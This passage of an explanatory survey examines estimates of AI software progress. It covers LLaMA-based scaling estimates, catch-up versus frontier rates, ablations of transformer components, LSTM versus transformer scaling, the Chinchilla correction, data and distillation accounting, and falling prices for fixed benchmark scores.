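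Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. When Anson Ho and his co-authors followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9× a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and attributes about 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithms. If training compute grew 4× a year and the horizon depends on effective compute, that share corresponds to software progress of 3.3× a year. This is close to the paper's estimate as listed in a later review by Anson Ho, which is 3× a year with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×.

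### How the choice of models changes the answer

The three LLaMA families lead to very different estimates of software progress. Suppose the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units in a year, the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports, and training compute grows 4×. With the value of k from LLaMA 2, the calculation is:

1. k is 0.20, so a rise of 0.55 units takes e^(0.55/0.20), or 15.6 times, as much effective compute.
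2. Developers supplied 4× as ordinary compute.
3. Software must have supplied the rest: 15.6 ÷ 4 = 3.9× a year.

LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12. At that value, the same rise requires e^(0.55/0.12), or 98 times, as much effective compute, so software must have contributed 98 ÷ 4, or about 24× a year. Both calculations use the same figures for the best models' capability and compute. A lower k means extra compute improves a model less, so software has to account for more of the rise.

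The published estimates show the same split, with 4× from LLaMA 2, 5× from the original LLaMA and 20× from LLaMA 3.1. Anson Ho and his co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Estimating k from all models together would avoid relying on twelve models from one company, but it would probably make k too high. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach would attribute some of the software gains to compute and underestimate software progress.

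### The estimates compared

The table converts every result into a yearly factor. Its last two rows are judgements rather than results of a calculation.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 15 image classifiers | 1.7× | not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
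| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index of many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, around his guess of 20×) |
| Anson Ho (2026) | Review of the estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | None given | 4× | none given |

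Anson Ho's central guess of 10× a year, given in Epoch AI's newsletter, covers all training compute, including post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. He considers the evidence poor, but he doubts that several different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of training compute and did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. That comparison implies only 2× to 5× a year.

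*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei as saying "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year", which is equivalent to a halving every six months. As the head of Anthropic, he can see training results that outsiders cannot, but he did not explain how he arrived at the number. It may also double-count some hardware gains, so its closeness to the published 3× only weakly confirms that figure.

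Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and put software progress at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. His main source measures the compute needed to run a model at a fixed benchmark score, not the compute needed to train it. His result is lower than most recent ones partly because one of the four estimates, at about 1.1× a year, counts only gains that are the same at every scale, and because he left out the higher estimates by Scher and by Anson Ho and his co-authors. The choice between 2.5× and 10× a year matters a great deal to a forecast, because over three years the lower rate multiplies effective compute by about 16 and the higher one by 1,000.

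### Which way the errors push

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. Errors in these estimates raise the rate of progress that the fixed-level method finds. The method keeps the model with the least compute at each level, so an estimate that is far too low will usually set the trend, while one that is far too high will usually be discarded. An early version of Scher's analysis found progress of about 200× a year because the database listed far too little compute for a couple of models.

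Missing models can also raise the estimated rate. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models had probably passed some of these levels earlier with less compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate. The lines at low scores therefore start too high and fall too steeply. The effect is less certain at higher scores. OpenAI's o1 would have come before Grok 3 and may have taken less compute, which would make the line that includes Grok 3 less steep. But a commenter on Scher's post expects that leaving out models from companies like OpenAI usually makes the estimated rate too low.

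Benchmarks cause two problems. Models soon reach the top of each one, so researchers have only short records, which makes estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. Developers also train their models for the tests that everyone reports, which pushes estimates up because newer models improve more on the tests than on other work. Scher's index probably strengthens this effect because it includes tasks that require tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for two years earlier. Anson Ho would lower his estimate only slightly for this, since some of the gains do carry over to other tasks.

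Undercounted compute also pushes estimates up. Most compute figures cover only pre-training, so a model that improves through heavy post-training appears to have gained capability without using more compute. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though not for Grok 4.

Both methods also usually assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with compute. Some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few older ones at larger scale.

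### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a company has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much improvements in algorithms and data raise the capability of the best models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers need to know how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it, and they have to extrapolate that from smaller training runs.

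Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Using a catch-up rate to forecast the best models would then overstate their progress. But if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, there could be an opposite effect, because even a modest improvement from better algorithms would be worth a very large multiple of compute. Scher is unsure how strong this effect is for practical tasks.

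The commenter on Scher's post argued that his result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would easily be more efficient than these two, the commenter said, but that would show little about progress at the best laboratories. When Scher removed both models, his weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The commenter then accepted that the two models were not responsible for the result.

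Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, to fall about 20-fold within a year, and the commenter expected about 13-fold. But the commenter thought that even a correct prediction would overstate algorithmic progress, because newer models may be better trained for the tests. A rate of 10× to 20× a year is therefore better for estimating how soon other developers can match today's best models than how fast the best models will improve.

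### When laboratories differ

Ho and colleagues' equation accounts for software differences only by year, so it treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and can bias the result, since laboratories with better algorithms may also use more compute. Anson Ho, who reports the objection in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls it potentially devastating.

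A simplified example shows how the bias works. Suppose software improves 3× a year and compute grows 4×, so effective compute grows 12×. In a given year, laboratory B trains with 10 times as much compute as laboratory A and its software is twice as efficient, so it has 20 times as much effective compute. A researcher who assumes equal software attributes the whole difference in capability to the 10× difference in compute, and overestimates the effect of compute by a factor of ln 20 / ln 10, or 1.3. With this inflated value, the next year's improvement appears to take only 12^(1/1.3), or 6.8 times, as much effective compute. Dividing by the 4× growth in compute leaves 1.7× for software instead of the true 3×.

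The bias reverses if the laboratory with less compute has the better software. If A's software is twice as efficient, B has only 5 times as much effective compute, and the same calculation gives 8.7× a year for software. Whitfill's objection therefore means the estimate could be too high or too low. According to Anson Ho, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Taken literally, that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the effect of compute within a single developer's family of models, which removes this bias from k but makes the estimate depend on very few models.

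Differences between laboratories can cause even larger errors when researchers compare individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this gap as one month of software progress gives a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The two companies had different methods and had chosen to use different amounts of compute. Most of that difference probably existed before either model came out, so the gap does not measure industry-wide progress during that month.

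One such model greatly changed some of Scher's estimates. When he included less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the starting point for his four highest levels, and their yearly factors ranged from about 10⁸ to 10¹⁶. The median across all levels rose from 16× to 70×. His weighted average barely changed, because he had given those four levels a weight of zero.

A longer record reduces this error. A fivefold difference between two companies multiplies the estimated yearly factor by 244 million if their models came out a month apart, by 5 if a year apart, and by 1.7 if three years apart.

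## Finding which changes produced the gains

Researchers can estimate total software progress from the record of past models, but to find which changes produced it, they have to retrain models with and without each change. Gundlach and colleagues did this to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data produced most of the gain they could explain. Both changes are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, whereas scale-invariant innovations save about the same proportion at every size.

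### Removing one component at a time

An ablation experiment measures what a component contributes by taking it out. Gundlach and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. Train a small modern transformer, here with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter.
2. Swap one component for its older counterpart and train again, trying several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) so that a bad setting does not handicap the older version.
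3. Calculate the newer component's compute-equivalent gain at a loss that every version reaches, in this case 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
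| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

No single change reached 2×.

### How these changes save compute

Each layer of a network feeds the next, so numbers that grow slightly at every layer can become very large by the end. Training then has to take small steps. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers for each token to a standard mean and spread, which makes larger steps safe. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an LSTM that needed only 60% as many training steps with layer normalisation, a gain of 1.67×. RMSNorm is a simpler version that does not subtract the mean. Where the normalisation is placed matters more than this simplification. Modern transformers normalise a copy of the numbers before each layer's calculation and leave the originals unnormalised, which makes deep networks more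 stable to train.

Attention on its own ignores word order. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position, so the network had to learn to infer distances from absolute positions. Rotary encoding instead rotates the two lists of numbers that attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. The comparison then depends on the difference between the angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens and expect the gain to vary with passage length.

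An optimiser turns the measured error into adjustments to the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter. Adam and its variant AdamW set a separate step size for each parameter, based on how large its recent adjustments have been. This helps when some parts of the network need much larger adjustments than others. Some researchers have made stochastic gradient descent perform nearly as well by choosing its settings carefully, so part of the 1.67× gain may reflect tuning.

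A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore store far more parameters without more arithmetic per token. In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, N counts only the parameters each token uses. Because routing is hard to get right in tiny models, Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts themselves and instead used a figure from other studies, a gain of at most 2×.

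### Why the parts do not multiply

If each change worked independently, the total gain would be the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by building a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Based on the ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

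The first shortfall accounts for most of the second. The predicted 21.7× is 3.55× multiplied by a 6.1× gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer. Replacing 3.55× with the measured 1.33× gives 8.1×, close to the measured total of 7.9×.

The likely reason is that researchers choose components to suit each other. Adam helps transformers, for example, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. An old component can therefore hurt performance more in a modern design than in its original one, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it is.

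The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs showed a gain of 2.7×, much closer to the prediction. Sanderson and colleagues also found less overlap. In their model of about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave 3.48×, compared with 3.65× from multiplying their separate gains. They took the strong combined result as a sign that the changes reinforce each other, but a combined gain below the product suggests that they overlap slightly.

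### Training both designs at many sizes

An ablation at one size cannot show whether a gain grows with compute. For that, researchers train both designs at many sizes and fit a line to each on a graph with logarithmic axes. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, the largest with roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. They fitted

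L − 1.9 = A × C^(−γ)

where C is again training compute, 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss, and A and γ are constants for each design. The exponent γ is the slope of the line.

| Design | A | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The factor of compute separating two designs is the same at every loss only if their slopes are equal. An LSTM with compute C′ matches a modern transformer with compute C when 39.7 × C′^(−0.067) equals 86.2 × C^(−0.093). The transformer's advantage, C′/C, therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4. In the experiment, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at the lowest loss compared.

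The two transformers have almost the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later refinements as scale-invariant. Sanderson and colleagues attribute the transformer's growing advantage mainly to its ability to process all tokens at once. Parallel processing shortens training but does not reduce the number of operations, so it cannot explain a difference in slope when the horizontal axis is FLOP.

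### Why the Kaplan allocation loses more as compute grows

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more data, or do both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this left models with too little training data. The corrected allocation is named after their model, Chinchilla.

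To calculate the effect of the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues put both allocations into Hoffmann's scaling law, in which a finite model size N adds loss proportional to N^(−0.34) and a finite dataset size D adds loss proportional to D^(−0.28).

1. Under Kaplan's allocation, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. The model penalty then falls as C^(−0.25), since 0.73 × 0.34 is 0.25, but the data penalty falls only as C^(−0.076).
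2. Under the Chinchilla allocation, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55, and both penalties fall as C^(−0.154).
3. In large runs, the slowly falling data penalty makes up nearly all of the Kaplan model's reducible loss. A Chinchilla run can match it with compute C′, where C′ grows as C^(0.076/0.154), or C^0.49.
4. The gain, C/C′, therefore grows as C^0.51, or about 3.2× for each tenfold increase in compute.

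At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives a model with 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. With the constants above, the best choice is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The Kaplan model has a model-size penalty of 0.06 and a data penalty of 0.37, for a total of 0.43. The Chinchilla model has penalties of 0.14 and 0.17, for a total of about 0.32.

The full formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8× at 10²¹, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 7.3× at 10²³. This may explain why the error lasted two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

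### Building up the total

Gundlach and colleagues can explain only a 76× gain at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. They get this by multiplying the measured 7.9× by figures from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. The gain they set out to explain is 22,000×, about 290 times as large.

Extrapolating the slopes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they assign to 2023, closes most of the gap. The total becomes 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. It has three factors, which multiply to the total apart from rounding:

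| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of 1,309×, which is 88% of the total 3,360× gain on a log scale (ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 7.18 / 8.12). Dividing 1,309 by 3,360 would give 39%, but shares calculated that way do not add up to 100%.

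The 352× and the 3.7× are not independent measurements. Gundlach and colleagues never trained a Kaplan-style model. They took the fitted line for the retro transformer and used the formula to subtract what the poor allocation would have cost. The Chinchilla calculation therefore determines how the 1,309× is split between the two changes, but not how large it is. That number depends on the two fitted lines:

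1. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the retro transformer's reducible loss is 74.9 × (1.3 × 10²²)^(−0.089), or 0.81.
2. For an LSTM to reach 0.81, its compute has to satisfy 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 0.81, which gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. The ratio is about 1,400. The exponents in the table are rounded, which probably explains the difference from 1,309.

Other accounts of this work often quote different numbers because they rely on its first version. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the research, summarized that version in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which extrapolates to 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025 and attributes 91% of the gain to the two changes. The latest version stops at 2023, so the two versions' totals are not directly comparable.

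The result also means that some developers have gained more than others from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in that time.

### Progress that depends on the reference

When gains depend on scale, measured progress also depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Suppose a company trains a transformer with 10²⁰ FLOP in 2019 and another with 10²² FLOP in 2023, using the same design, data and training method. Suppose an LSTM would need 50 times as much compute to match the 2019 model. The slopes above imply that the transformer's advantage grows sixfold when its compute grows a hundredfold, so an LSTM would need 300 times as much compute to match the 2023 model.

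The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM has risen from 50 to 300, or 57% a year. Its gain over the 2019 transformer is 1, because the method has not changed. Both calculations are correct. The gain over the LSTM rose because the transformer's advantage is greater in larger runs, even though nobody has discovered anything since 2019.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The measured gain grows 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at 2× when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

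A forecaster who multiplies a growth rate measured against an LSTM by the growth in compute is relying on compute to keep growing. The calculation also gives little information about how often researchers find new methods. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 22,000× estimate, largely accepts this criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

It is less clear how far the problem distorts the older estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the estimate's data include many models from after 2018, trained with very different amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fitted equation should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter conceded that the close correlation between time and compute makes this a weak safeguard.

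### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformers in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends their line by five orders of magnitude. It extends the LSTM line to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. Both lines fit the measured points very well, but that doesn't show whether they stay straight beyond those points.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and rotated the line around that point, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and held the constant A fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second method also changes the losses within the range they measured, so the narrower interval is the better guide. The share of the gain from the two large changes varies much less than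 the total. If the scale-invariant part stays at 2.6×, that share is 85% when the total is 485× and 91% when it is 35,860×.

Poor tuning of the LSTM could bias the slopes. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and confirmed that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer version, but better settings at larger sizes might still steepen the LSTM's line. The short passages probably bias the comparison in the LSTM's favor, because its poor memory for distant details matters less over 128 tokens.

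Other estimates of the transformer's advantage are lower. Ho and colleagues used their fitted equation to compare transformers with the other designs in their data and got a gain of 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. That would be about 20% of all software progress in the period they studied, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 72%. Sanderson and colleagues used the translation tests in the original 2017 transformer paper. The smaller transformer there used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a leading rival used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. A larger transformer matched a system that had used about 50 times as much compute.

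At 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the fitted lines predict an advantage of about 90× over an LSTM, four times the advantage in the first of these comparisons. This check is loose because the task was different and the baseline in at least the second comparison was a group of convolutional networks rather than a single LSTM. Still, it suggests that the extrapolation may already be too steep at a compute level far below that of 2023.

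### Gains that need no extra compute

Sanderson and colleagues looked for improvements that a developer without large clusters could use. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted how many steps each version needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
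|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of them. Both changes made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger model's efficiency roughly unchanged, so Sanderson and colleagues classify them as scale-dependent. They classify the other changes as scale-invariant and conclude that models could keep improving even if nobody had access to more compute.

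The experiment supports that conclusion only in part. The combined gain of the supposedly scale-invariant changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop might be an artefact of stopping every run after 50,000 steps, long before training had converged, but the result does little to show that the gains hold at every scale. The baseline also lacked layer normalisation, which the transformer has had since 2017, so some of the 3.48× gain is not recent progress. The results for the other two changes are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' own definition.

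The two groups' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Sanderson and colleagues also found that the largest gains, including those from the transformer, tend to depend on compute, and Gundlach and colleagues also found real gains in small models.

The estimates for mixture-of-experts are harder to reconcile. Sanderson and colleagues credit it with a gain of 7× to 11× and consider it scale-dependent, although the upper figure compares two models that differ in many other ways. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, both rising with compute. These two studies disagree too much for a forecaster to rely on either number. If they are right that the gain rises with compute, Gundlach and colleagues have misclassified mixture-of-experts as scale-independent, and the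 scale-dependent share is higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better methods for scaling the number of experts came after 2023, when their study ends.

### What the experiments leave out

The 3,360× gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They suggest that the rest could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the slopes. Even if the rest came entirely from scale-invariant changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for 72% of the total on a log scale (ln 1,309 / ln 22,000).

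A critic of Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the ablations had not covered, and claimed that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2× by itself. One of the researchers replied that these techniques fall outside the period they studied. The objection still matters for forecasts, because a breakdown of progress up to mid-2023 may not describe later years. Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

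Data are a more serious omission. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset throughout, because losses on different texts are hard to compare. Their 3× figure for better data comes from a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, but the best new one gave a gain of about 10×. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Taken at face value, their results suggest that most of the progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2024 came from data rather than from changes in the model.

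Loss also doesn't measure most of what post-training adds. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends strongly on scale, since a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how that gain varies with compute.

### What a larger experiment would have to show

Researchers could test the fitted lines at moderate cost. According to the lines, a retro transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP should be about 130 times as efficient as an LSTM, so the LSTM would need 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to match it. At the earlier illustrative rate of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that run would cost about $1,800. The real cost would be several times higher, because LSTMs run inefficiently on AI chips and the researchers would have to tune the settings at each size. If the advantage were still close to 130×, the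 extrapolation would have held over two more orders of magnitude of compute for the transformer and four for the LSTM. If the advantage had levelled off at 20× or 30×, the total of 3,360× would be far too high, and the transformer's share would shrink.

The same experiment should use passages of several thousand tokens. It should also repeat the ablations at three or more sizes, because Gundlach and colleagues did not measure a slope for each small change. Finally, it should train models using complete recipes from 2017 and 2023, each on both old and new data, and compare them on benchmarks as well as loss. This would separate the data's contribution from the model's and show how much the two depend on each other.

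Small tests can also make a good idea look bad. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. A laboratory that tested multi-query attention only at 50 million parameters would have seen training efficiency fall by a third and might have dropped the idea. Forethought adds that large runs make such ideas easier to recognise, because at that scale even a badly implemented transformer would clearly beat a well-tuned LSTM.

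## Counting data, post-training and inference methods

The retraining experiments provide little evidence about the effects of better data, post-training or longer reasoning at inference. Each of these can raise a model's scores while adding little to its recorded training compute. Estimates of software progress therefore tend to include their effects without showing how much each contributed.

### The case that better data did most of the work

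In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because better data account for most of the progress they call algorithmic. He thinks few changes to architectures or training methods have had a large effect. He considers reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the main exception, though it also depends on good data.

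Developers improve data by filtering web pages, for instance with a small model trained to predict which pages will help training. They use AI models to write synthetic data, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and answers, and build copies of websites and software in which a model can practise. They also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

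Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025. It has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He believes matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. He also cites two data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenue of about $1 billion. He thinks most of that revenue comes from AI laboratories.

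This evidence is weaker than the claim. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. High spending shows that companies value the data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data save. Newer datasets also contain many questions that resemble the benchmarks, which may inflate the measured gain. Millidge calls his own evidence "just vibes" and proposes an experiment that would train designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, with the same compute.

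Patel and Han came close to running this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing 2019 data with 2025 data gave a 12× gain, and replacing the 2019 model design with a 2025 one gave 3.7×. Making both changes gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year, much less than the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Because the gains from data and model design overlap, the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose each gain is measured separately from the 2019 baseline. If data are counted first, model design adds only 1.25×, and data account for 92% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If model design is counted first, data add about 4×, or 52% of the total on the same scale.

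Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment tested filtering but not synthetic or expert data. It may therefore understate how much data contributed. It may also understate the model's contribution, because many design changes mainly keep very large runs stable. Patel and Han add that filtering probably helps small models more than large ones.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, partly agrees with Millidge. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in architecture look too small to explain that. But some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so he doubts that Millidge's explanation is enough to account for the gains. His objection applies mainly to distillation and synthetic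 data, because those studies still include gains from filtering and expert data. Excluding distilled models also depends on developers disclosing how they trained them.

Comparisons of existing models rarely settle the question. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, cites DeepMind's Gopher from 2021. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Gopher matched two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute and without distillation. The commenter saw this as a large gain from methods DeepMind had not described. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. The training methods and the data both differed, so the comparison fits either explanation.

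### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. A larger "teacher" model can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the "student" model learns more from each token of text. The teacher can also write complete answers that include their reasoning and are often clearer than web text.

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, and took 3% of the compute to train. That is a gain of about 33× if only DistilBERT's training run is counted. But DistilBERT was trained using BERT, so a developer starting from nothing would have had to train both models, using 103% of BERT's compute, and would have saved no training compute.

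Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter per token, and the student trains on them with 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model to the student's level without a teacher would take 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1 × 10²⁴ | 10× |
| Student's training and the teacher's writing | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5× |
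| The same, plus a twentieth of the teacher's training | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4× |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 0.1× |

A follower who can buy the teacher's output should use the 5× figure, adjusted for the price of that output. A laboratory that trains its own teacher should include a share of the teacher's training cost, which is smaller if the teacher has many students or earns money as a product. Public compute estimates usually cover only the student.

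Leaving out the teacher also inflates the rate of progress if later models use distillation more than earlier ones. If software actually improves 3× a year and distillation adds an uncounted 10× over two years, the measured rate is 3 × √10, or about 9.5× a year. The problem is probably smaller for the best models, but Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

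### The falling price of a fixed score

Distillation also matters for estimates based on price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the cost of a given benchmark score falls. The lead author also led the study of LSTMs and transformers. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

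log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% confidence intervals for all models. GPQA Diamond covers difficult science questions, AIME covers competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified covers software repairs.

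| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | too few models | too few models |

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the last column, about 3× a year, as algorithmic progress. They removed hardware gains by assuming that costs fall 30% a year, but the source they cite gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would put algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. The newer hardware figure of 49% a year would put it at 3.1×, so the correction makes little difference.

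The choice of models matters much more. With all open-weight models included, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2× a year, less than the hardware gain alone. The rate also varied with the score, from 31× a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores to 1.7× in the lowest.

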